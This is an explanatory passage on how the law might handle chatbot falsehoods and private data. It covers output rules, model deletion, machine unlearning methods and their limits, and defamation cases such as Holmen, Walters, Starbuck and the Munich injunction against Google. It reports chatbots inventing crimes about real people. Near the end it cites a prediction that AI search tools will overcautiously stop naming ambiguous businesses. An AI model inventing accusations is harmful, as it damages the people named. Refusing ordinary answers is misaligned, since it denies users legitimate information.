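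## The case for regulating outputs and uses instead of model contents

Even a developer that knows which records to leave out cannot guarantee what its new model will generate. The model may still infer a private fact about someone whose records were left out, or generate a claim about a criminal conviction that appeared in no record. Supporters of a third position conclude that the law should specify which harms must not happen and let developers choose how to prevent them. In the case of the woman whose address leaked, the law would prohibit the chatbot from disclosing it. The developer could comply with a filter, further training or a new model, and an authority would judge compliance by the answers that reach users.

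Rules on use cover what people do with a model and its answers. For example, a law could forbid landlords from using a chatbot's guesses about tenants' health to screen them, whether the guesses come from memorised records or from inference. The law would apply even if the model was trained entirely on lawful data.

EU law offers a precedent for controlling what reaches people without deleting the underlying information. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove links from Google's results for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues explain that Google had to hide the links from searchers in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its own storage. The court accepted an imperfect barrier, requiring measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people from reaching the links by searching for the name. But a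 chatbot's accusation is harder to block than a known list of links, because the chatbot can word it in endless ways.

### What a developer can target

Much of the technical support for this position comes from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which Bogen and colleagues published as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They distinguish three kinds of information that someone might want a model to unlearn:

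- Observed information is data that the model received during training, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567".
- Latent information is what the model derives from patterns across that data.
- Higher-order concepts combine observed and latent information into knowledge or skills, such as what a model has learned about Marie Curie or its ability to reason mathematically.

Removal can target only observed information, such as the woman's address. The schoolteacher's false conviction would count as latent information, which need not be true. Knowing how to make a toxic gas falls somewhere between latent information and a higher-order concept, and Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Suppression, unlike removal, can target the conviction and the gas instructions, though with varying success.

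### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can do:

- Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data. If a law requires a company to take someone's medical record out of its training data, a filter that hides the record probably does not comply.
- Removing training data does not guarantee that similar outputs stop. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable one, because the data includes people's own photographs of the character.
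- A model is not the same thing as its outputs, which also depend on what users type. A developer can remove a chemistry paper and retrain, but a user who pastes the paper into the chat may get the same explanation of it as before.
- Outputs are not the same thing as their uses. Someone who has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may ask about one chemical reaction. The answer is harmless on its own, but it may be the piece that this user was missing.
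- Unlearning can have unintended consequences. To stop a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice that infringe nobody's copyright.

The Mickey Mouse drawing and the pasted paper are good evidence for regulating outputs, because in both cases the unwanted output appears even though the developer kept the material out of training. The medical record is evidence against regulating outputs alone, because some people object to a company using their data at all. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is a lack of consent.

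The question about a single reaction shows why the position also needs rules on use. An output rule must either allow the answer, which helps the poisoner, or block it for chemistry students too. A rule against making the gas applies only to the poisoner, although it may not take effect until the poisoner has the instructions.

Output rules share the problem of the cartoon mice, since a filter can also block too much. The rules can also be hard to define. In US copyright law, infringement depends on whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which no formula can settle, and a parody may be lawful where a plain copy is not. Dangerous knowledge is similarly hard to define. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum.

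### Reasonable best efforts

If no method can guarantee what a model generates, no developer of a general chatbot can be sure of obeying a rule that forbids every harmful answer. Bogen and colleagues compare such a model with a personal computer, which nobody can build to allow every use except fraud. They contrast this with a toaster, which nobody can use to design a bioweapon but which can do little besides make toast.

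They advise policymakers to decide, for each area of law, what counts as "reasonable best efforts". A regulator might expect a company to remove specific training data and suppress related information in the model's outputs. If the company did both and the model still generated something close to the removed data, the regulator would ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to put things right, rather than seek massive fines. For private data, the test could be how hard it is to extract the information after the fix, measured by red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

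This advice only partly supports the third position, because the best efforts in the example include removing data as well as controlling outputs. It also weakens the promise that the law will specify what must not happen. If a developer takes every reasonable step and its chatbot still calls the schoolteacher a fraudster, he is harmed even though the developer may have broken no rule. Legislators could reduce this problem by separating the penalty from the remedy, so that a developer that had made reasonable efforts would avoid a fine but would still have to stop the false statement once it knew of it.

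In 2025, Bogen and colleagues thought unlearning techniques were unlikely to improve significantly soon. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) are more hopeful in *Forget Me Not?*. They call unlearning a contested but "vital new tool" and propose ways to build it into privacy enforcement alongside other protections. If they are right, a rule that doesn't prescribe a method would let developers adopt better ones without a change in the law.

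### When deletion fits the harm

A court or agency concerned with a model's use can still order the model destroyed. Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that model deletion orders are two different remedies, as Margot Kaminski explains in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews. A data-based order addresses how a company made its model, as in the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases, and follows the principle that wrongdoers should not keep their profits. A use-based order addresses the harm a model causes, even if it was trained lawfully. It resembles a product recall, which requires a pattern of hazardous defects but no proof that the maker did anything wrong.

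Lee finds that deleting a model often misses the company at fault and hurts others. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a debt collector all build products on the same model, and the debt collector uses its product to threaten people. Destroying the model would take a working service away from the hospital and the bank, while the debt collector could move to another model.

Deletion can also fail to address the conduct that caused the harm. In the Rite Aid case, deleting models developed from customers' images could not stop staff from following and searching people on weak evidence. The five-year ban on using the technology addressed that conduct more directly.

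According to Jotwell, Lee notes that measures in ordinary product recalls range from warning labels and minor repairs to ending production and refunding buyers. Deleting a model may still be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. For example, deletion might be justified for a model that reliably guided novices through making a weapon, whatever data its developer used.

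Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, criticises data-based orders for a different reason. He calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, of which Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 1.18 million, or 0.000009%. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy all of GPT-4, including its ability to write software and translate, which owes little or nothing to Shakespeare.

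Traditional disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up only the profit from their wrongdoing. Cambridge Analytica's models seem to have drawn most or all of their value from the unlawful data, so Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion was plausibly proportionate there. He worries more about future private lawsuits, in which a claimant with a small loss could extract a large settlement by threatening a company's most valuable asset.

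His test starts with how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the answer is most of it, deletion is a reasonable measure of what the company gained. If it is only a little, a court could still order deletion after considering three other matters:

- how culpable the company was, including whether it knew that the data was unlawful;
- how the hardship to the claimant if the model survives compares with the hardship to the company and third parties if it does not;
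- whether a narrower remedy, such as further training, unlearning or a filter, would be enough.

Under this test, a developer that knowingly trained on stolen medical files could lose its model even if the files added little to the model's value, while one that unknowingly collected a few unlawful web pages would more likely have to install a filter.

In her review for Jotwell, Kaminski objects that the first step could undo one of deletion's main benefits. Privacy harms are hard to price, and deletion spares courts from pricing them. Estimating how much value the unlawful data added brings back a similar difficulty. Wilf-Townsend himself calls this valuation complex because it depends on the data's quality as well as its amount. The data's share of tokens is easy to calculate but may badly understate the value of a small, rare dataset.

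### Whether a model contains personal data

The case for regulating outputs would be stronger in Europe if language models contained no personal data, because the right to erasure would then not apply to the models themselves. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models contain no personal data.

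The regulator begins its argument with tokens, the fragments of text that software turns into numbers. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") is split into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, as in "Mühe" ("effort"). The regulator regards this as a pattern in the language, not a fact about Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike a fragment such as "ller", those exist to point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person.

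The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information draws three conclusions from this. Merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. People's rights to access, correction and erasure apply to the AI system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model. Developers must obey data protection law during training, but a breach at that stage does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model. The schoolteacher could therefore ask a company to correct its chatbot's outputs about him, but could not demand a change to the weights.

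The regulator accepts that researchers have extracted training text from models but doubts this proves the models store personal data, partly because some matches may be coincidences. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone also counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort, and the regulator thinks extraction attacks may fail both tests. One research team reported an attack that cost about $200. The regulator replies that this figure covers only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of training data.

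The argument that a model contains only fragments that reveal nothing individually is weak, because the same is true of the characters in a printed letter. The test is whether someone can recover the whole message, and Subramani and colleagues recovered some personal details exactly from the Pythia models. The argument that recovery takes effort is better, since they had to supply the words that came before each detail.

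The EDPB took a different view in December 2024. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, its position is that models trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases. Hamburg draws one conclusion for all language models, while the EDPB wants evidence about how easily someone could extract data from each model. The two also disagree about whether unlawful training can affect the lawfulness of later use.

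Other German authorities have not followed Hamburg. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), says language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The authority in Baden-Württemberg holds that a person may be identifiable even from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Denmark's authority agrees with Hamburg and compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

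The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle view in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the outputs. The same weights might then contain personal data for a company that runs a public chatbot, but none for a factory that uses them only to sort invoices.

Supporters of output rules can accept, contrary to Hamburg's view, that a model contains personal data and still argue that controlling its answers protects people better. But if the EDPB is right, EU law already applies to many models as well as their outputs, so a regime that ignored model contents would need new legislation.

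### Leaked weights and repeated complaints

Critics object that a rule on outputs leaves personal data inside a model that someone may steal, copy or publish. A developer can comply for years with a good filter, but if the weights leak, anyone with the right prompt can extract a person's address. Even the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information tells organisations to guard against extraction attacks, which would be unnecessary if models could not reveal personal data.

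Supporters can reply that releasing weights is a use that the law can regulate. A developer would have to show that a model meets the output rules without any filter before publishing it, which might require retraining. A developer that kept its weights private would have to secure them. This reply works better for planned releases than for theft, because a security duty may reduce the chance of a leak but does not protect anyone after one. There is therefore good reason to require developers to remove highly sensitive records and weapons knowledge from models where feasible, even if the filter has never failed.

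The other objection is that the person harmed has to find the harmful answers. The schoolteacher may get one false statement blocked and then learn that the chatbot makes the same accusation in Spanish, or that a competitor's chatbot makes a new one. He cannot see what either chatbot tells a prospective employer. Few people in his position complain. In a draft framework on court remedies for harmful platform design, Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) reports that use of harm-reduction tools and user controls on digital platforms has historically been low, and expects only a minority of harmed users to use them.

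The teacher would still have to do this work after removal, because a retrained model can invent a new accusation. Output rules could also put more of the burden on the developer. After one valid complaint, the law could require the developer to test different wordings and languages, repeat the tests for every new version, and fix any problems it finds without waiting for the teacher to complain again.

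Courts could base such duties on earlier remedies. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) draws on a review of nearly 100 of them, including FTC settlements and public health cases, to help courts choose enforceable measures for specific harms from social media and chatbots. But a duty on one developer does not bind its competitors. The teacher still has to approach each of them himself unless the law makes companies share complaints, which would spread the false accusation further.

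## False statements about people: what there is to correct

A remedy for a model's false statement has to act on a document in the training data, the model's weights or the answer that reaches the user. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a schoolteacher served two years in prison for fraud, there is no article to correct, as there would be if a newspaper had printed the claim. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently an hour later.

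### How a model fills a gap

A model writes by predicting likely next words, so its answers about a person depend on how much its training data contains about them. For a head of state, thousands of documents make the same next words likely. For the schoolteacher, the training data may contain only one school newsletter and two lists of race results, with nothing about his past. But the model has also learned from a vast number of news stories that a text about a named person usually explains what the person is known for.

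Suppose the model gives a 10% chance to an opening such as "He gained attention after", and 90% to harmless openings or a statement that it has no information. If 1,000 people ask about the teacher, about 100 will get the first opening. The model then chooses each new word to fit the words before it. Stories about someone gaining attention often involve a trial, a criminal charge and a prison sentence, so the model may add these details. The text becomes more specific and convincing as it goes on, but no step checks it against a record of what happened.

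In one American case, ChatGPT misdescribed a lawsuit filed after the training data for that version ended, so the data held no false account of the suit for OpenAI to delete. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, recounts how a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the suit, which involved a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not open the link he had supplied, according to the court order quoted by AEI, a US think tank. It still produced a summary, which falsely said that the suit accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money.

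Other false statements have a traceable cause. The German technology site heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a journalist who had reported on court cases for years. ChatGPT presented him as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he wrote about. His name appeared beside crimes in many articles, all of which may have been accurate. A developer could perhaps have prevented the mistake by leaving those articles out of the training data, but that would have meant excluding his life's work.

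Retraining on the same data doesn't supply the missing facts about a person. Training usually starts from random weights, so the new model may generate a different false statement, such as that the teacher is bankrupt rather than a fraudster. The developer could add an accurate biography to the data, but a private person would then have to provide more personal details for training to prevent false statements. Further training that rewards "I don't know" answers when information is lacking looks more promising, because it could protect everyone the training data says little about, including people who never complain.

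### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this happened. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. The answer also contained true details, as noyb points out: Holmen's home town is Trondheim, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to the real one.

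The answer therefore probably mixed memorised data with invention. A model could guess Trondheim, since it is one of Norway's largest cities, but it is less likely to also guess the number and sex of a man's children. If OpenAI did have training data about Holmen, it had something to remove. But removing that data would not have removed the invented murders, and the model would have had even less information about him the next time someone asked.

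noyb relies on the GDPR's duty of accuracy and wants the regulator to order two corrections. OpenAI should delete the defamatory output, and it should "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asks for a temporary limit on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine.

Deleting the output is much easier than fine-tuning the model. The output is a stored conversation, which OpenAI can delete like any other record. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and nobody could fully test whether every possible answer about the man is accurate. The campaign group noyb objects to personal data remaining in models, but here it asked OpenAI to correct the model in use rather than retrain it from the start or destroy it.

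### Web search as a correction

By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had released a new model that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to reappear. heise reported that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story. Search helps because it adds pages about the person to the text the model continues from, so the model has less to make up. But OpenAI had also changed the model, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search.

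noyb still suspects that the training data contains whatever led to the false statement. If the model invented the murders, there may be no such data, but the underlying worry is reasonable. The weights may still favour the story when search is switched off or finds nothing, or when another company builds a product on the same model without search. A regulator could examine this by asking the model about Holmen many times with search disabled.

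Search also works better for Holmen than it would for most people. Anyone who looks him up now finds articles, including one from heise, explaining that ChatGPT made up the story. The schoolteacher has no such coverage, and a search for his name may find only the newsletter and the race results. The model then has to avoid adding anything those pages don't contain, and it may fail to.

The Irish regulator has taken over as lead authority for the case. The last entry in noyb's case log dates from 30 June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in early 2026. By then, no authority had decided whether the web search was enough or whether OpenAI also had to change the model.

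### A wrong date of birth

noyb had filed an earlier complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, over a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise. The case has moved slowly. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the proceedings, records that the Austrian authority tried to conciliate and then decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending that December.

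A wrong birth date is harder to correct than a false murder story, though it seems far less serious. Holmen needs the chatbot to stop telling the false story, and refusing to answer questions about him would achieve that. The person in the 2024 complaint wanted the wrong date replaced with the right one, which blocking prompts can't do.

A model that has not learned a person's date of birth has almost no chance of producing it. If the person could have been born on any day in a 60-year period, there are about 22,000 possible dates. Search helps only if the date is online, where the person may not want it. Model editing might write the right date into the weights, if the edit held. The developer could also train the model to reply that it does not know, which would be accurate and would reveal nothing. This may satisfy the duty of accuracy, but it does not obviously satisfy the person's right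 to have a wrong date corrected.

### Filters on personal names

A developer that wants to be sure of stopping a false accusation can use an output filter to block every answer that contains the person's name. A name has only a few spellings, so this filter is much harder to evade than one that blocks the claim itself.

However, the filter matches letters, so it blocks the name whichever person it refers to. Suppose 40 people share the schoolteacher's name, including a surgeon and a town councillor. After the teacher's complaint, the chatbot can no longer tell a patient where the surgeon works, summarise the minutes of a council meeting or help the councillor write a signed letter. These people did not complain, and nobody has told them why the chatbot stops. The filter also hides everything true about the teacher, which would benefit a politician who wants to hide a bad record more than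 it benefits him.

The developer can narrow the filter by blocking the name only when it appears with the teacher's town or school. The filter would then stop blocking answers about the surgeon, but it would miss false answers about the teacher that mention neither. The developer could also use a second model to check for criminal accusations against any named person and block those not supported by a page the search tool found. This needs no list of names and would also protect people who have not complained. However, it could let false accusations through or block true ones, since the second model may misread a page and the search may miss the page that supports a true accusation.

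### Claims for damages in the United States

The American lawsuits are mainly about money, which a company can pay without changing its model. They matter for correction because their outcomes determine how much a company risks by leaving a falsehood in place.

Walters sued OpenAI over the embezzlement story in 2023, in what was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 and ordered no remedy. Goldman sets out the court's three grounds:

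- Riehl did not believe the story and established within 90 minutes that it was false. A reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings, as Riehl had, would not have taken it as fact.
- Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. The court refused to treat a developer as negligent merely because it knows that its model can make mistakes, since no company could then operate a language model, however careful it was.
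- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He had also never asked for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

Goldman thinks the case is too weak to offer many lessons, but observes that if warnings are enough to defeat such claims, there is little point in bringing them. The schoolteacher's position would differ from Walters's in one important way if an employer believed the chatbot and turned him down.

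Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his claim against Google in Delaware. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss it. The court has to treat Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage, so the decision does not establish what Google did. He is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

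The allegations illustrate how hard it is to correct an invented statement. Starbuck says he told Google in December 2023 that Bard, its chatbot at the time, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He lists 22 statements generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims of sexual assaults, a part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a shooting. Google does not claim that any of them is true.

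A Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023. All 22 statements date from 2025. If the allegations are accurate and Google did fix the first falsehood, the fix did not cover the later ones, which were about different things.

Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have solved the problem. Adams found no legal authority for requiring this so early in the case, so both sides can now gather evidence on it. Starbuck will need that evidence because, as a public figure, he has to prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk that they were. A company that did nothing about a specific warning when it could have acted is in a much worse position than one that never heard of the problem.

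Starbuck alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, but that number comes from Google's own chatbot and may be fabricated too. Adams accepted it only as a possibility.

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company in Minnesota, can cite more concrete losses. From September 2024, its staff found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the overview cited four sources, none of which supported the claim. Two concerned a real lawsuit against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River.

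The overview appears to have merged that lawsuit with pages about Wolf River, and the details varied with the search. One version dated the supposed lawsuit to April 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third added court judgments and $300,000 returned to customers. A filter that recognised only one version's wording would have missed the others.

A customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of the claim, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google is liable.

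Individuals can lose work in the same way. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because an AI summary identified him as a sex offender and a concert was cancelled, according to a summary in the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than any of these by ordering a company to stop. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26). Google's search box suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to people who typed the publisher's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview saying the business was known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

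Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. The court disagreed because the overview made connections that none of the linked pages made. It therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly liable for it. The court added that people would otherwise have no one to hold responsible, since they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation.

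Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly. Warnings had helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the Munich court held that a reader's ability to check a statement does not free the publisher from liability. An overview would also be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The order lists the statements that Google may not repeat and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It does not prescribe a method. Google could stop showing overviews for these searches, block the listed claims, or compare each overview with its sources before displaying it, a check that the court considered feasible. None of these requires changing the model's weights. Retraining alone would not be enough, since Google would still have to pay the fine if the retrained model made the same accusation.

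By the time of the judgment, Google had improved the result, and the overview for the same search included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that an injunction was no longer necessary. The court granted it anyway, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again.

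This is an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google has objected to it (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court relied on German personality rights rather than the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. Personality rights protect individuals as well as companies, so the schoolteacher could try the same route. But he would have to list the statements he wanted banned, so an order would not cover a new accusation, such as tax evasion, made next year.

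An order like this may also make companies overcautious. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that search tools that generate answers will stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous. A small firm with a common name could then disappear from the answers without having done anything wrong, much like the teacher's namesakes. Confirming this prediction would require comparing answers from before and after the ruling.

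### Which position fits invented statements

Rules on outputs handle invented statements best because they apply wherever the falsehood came from. The Munich court could enforce such a rule without working out why the model had produced the statement. The developer will usually comply by correcting the product in use, through search, filters or checks against sources, so the first and third positions largely coincide. Retraining or deletion is the weakest of the three positions, because there is often no document to leave out of the training data and the next model may invent something else.

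The Minnesota and Munich cases are a reason not to rely on search alone. In both, AI Overviews had web pages to draw on and still, on the evidence so far, attributed other companies' misconduct to the wrong business. Search corrected the answer about Holmen, but answers based on search still need a check that the pages support them.

Repeated testing could weaken the case for output rules. If a corrected chatbot keeps repeating the false murder story about Holmen in other languages, or whenever search fails, the developer has good reason to change the weights. If a tester asks about him 1,000 times and the murders never appear, the chatbot probably mentions them in fewer than 0.3% of answers, which may be good enough for a man few strangers look up. The case for retraining would also be stronger if researchers could trace most invented accusations to a small set of documents, as with the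 court reporter, and show that models trained without those documents don't make the same accusations or invent others in their place.

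## Whether unlearning removes what it targets

A developer can use unlearning to try to remove information, such as a person's home address, from a model's weights without retraining the model. On the small models that researchers use for tests, this can take only minutes. If unlearning works, a company can honour an erasure request at low cost, and copies of the weights keep the correction. If it only makes the address harder to extract, it is another form of suppression, and the company has not carried out a court order to remove the address.

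### The formal aim

Researchers define unlearning as successful if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from the start on the same data without the forget set. Here, the forget set is every document that contains the address.

The comparison is statistical because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and may take the documents in a different order, so they produce slightly different models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition that draws on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much one person's record can affect a result. For every set R of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

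Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

Unlearning and retraining must produce models with any given property about equally often. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, the two probabilities are equal for every property.

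Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and R contains every model that gives out the woman's address when asked. If 1% of retrained models would give it out by chance, at most about 1.2% of unlearned models may do so. The other inequality limits how much other knowledge unlearning can remove. If 90% of retrained models can name the capital of Peru, at least 81% of unlearned models must also be able to.

Nobody can check these inequalities directly on a large model, because that would take many retraining runs, and developers use unlearning because retraining is too expensive. Researchers instead test whether the model still answers questions about the forget set, whether it still answers other questions, and whether an outsider can tell what the developer removed.

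The definition also allows an unlearned model to keep answering questions about the forgotten material. If a document outside F contains the same address, a retrained model might learn it from there, and a correctly unlearned model should then give it too.

### Three ways to change the weights

The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, reverses training. During training, an algorithm lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns the real next word a low probability. To unlearn the address, the developer runs the documents in F through the model again and adjusts the weights to raise the loss, so the address becomes a less likely continuation of her name. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that this method has no built-in stopping point. It can keep making the address less likely long after the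 model has stopped producing it, and damage unrelated answers in the process.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It treats each text in F as an example of a bad answer and compares how likely the text is now with how likely it was before unlearning began. If r is the logarithm of that ratio, the developer minimises this loss, averaged over the forget set:

−(2/β) × log σ(−βr)

The push on the weights is proportional to σ(βr), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the push shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 1, the push falls to about one five-hundredth of its original size once the text has become 1,000 times less likely.

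Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a word. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), RMU changes the weights so that texts in F produce activations close to a fixed list of random numbers, while the activations for a sample of other texts stay close to what they were. The model then has little meaningful information to use when answering a question about the forgotten subject.

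Developers usually add a similar protection to gradient ascent and NPO by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on retained data. In NPO tests that the survey describes, strengthening this penalty improved both forgetting and general performance up to a point, but further increases weakened the forgetting.

Gradient ascent and NPO make certain text unlikely, and RMU scrambles the signals that lead to it. None of these methods calculates what F contributed to the weights and subtracts it. Di Gennaro and colleagues add that losses that make text unlikely specify what the model should stop saying but not what it should do instead. A model that has unlearned the woman's address might decline to answer or give somebody else's address.

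### Why training history matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large class of methods cannot reliably reach the formal aim. The paper calls these methods local because they calculate their changes from the forget set alone. Gradient ascent and NPO are local unless the developer adds a penalty based on retained data.

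The problem arises because developers train language models in stages. Two models trained on the same data in a different order can end up with different weights. A local method has no information about that order, so it applies the same rule to both.

The proof concerns linear regression with more adjustable numbers than the data can pin down, a much simpler kind of model than a language model. One copy trains on dataset A and then on B, and another trains on B and then on A. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. After enough steps, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

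c × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps, and c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the training settings. If ρ is 0.1, this minimum grows by 21% with every step and nearly 14,000-fold over 50 steps. Since the two models move ever further apart, they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

The gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, while two retrained models differ by a fixed amount. The method therefore does not work for long even if each model has its own target, as a developer might argue it should because retraining would follow the original order.

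Yu and colleagues then tested five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last in the training order, then made every version unlearn them. They chose refusals to study the effect of order, not because models should forget them.

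Gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. In almost every combination of model and method, forgetting was slowest right after learning. On the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of learning.

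The training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer removed another. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model with 3 billion weights two wordings of the same unwanted answers, then made it unlearn one. The model retained the other wording in four of the six training orders they tried. In the woman's case, this would be like a model forgetting "14 Mill Lane" but still giving "Mill Lane, number 14".

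Yu and colleagues' result does not cover methods that use retained data, certified procedures (which offer mathematical guarantees under stronger assumptions), or methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as splitting the data in advance so that only one part needs retraining. But the experiments give regulators good reason not to approve a local method once and accept it everywhere, because success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another with a different training history. A company that builds on someone else's open weights may not know that history.

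### What the word should mean

Triantafillou and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems. They call the first "untraining", which means removing the influence of a specific set of examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including where it appears in examples outside the set.

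They illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles because the data contains many others, but it fails on the forgotten star because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on circles and stars in general. The right comparison for unlearning is therefore a model trained without any circles or stars, not one trained without those three examples.

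Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, agree that researchers have mixed up these problems but propose nearly the opposite terms. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified forget set.

| Aim | Term used by Triantafillou and colleagues | Term used by Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of particular documents | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
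| Remove a subject, skill or behaviour | Unlearning | Suppression, editing, refusal or another term, depending on the method |

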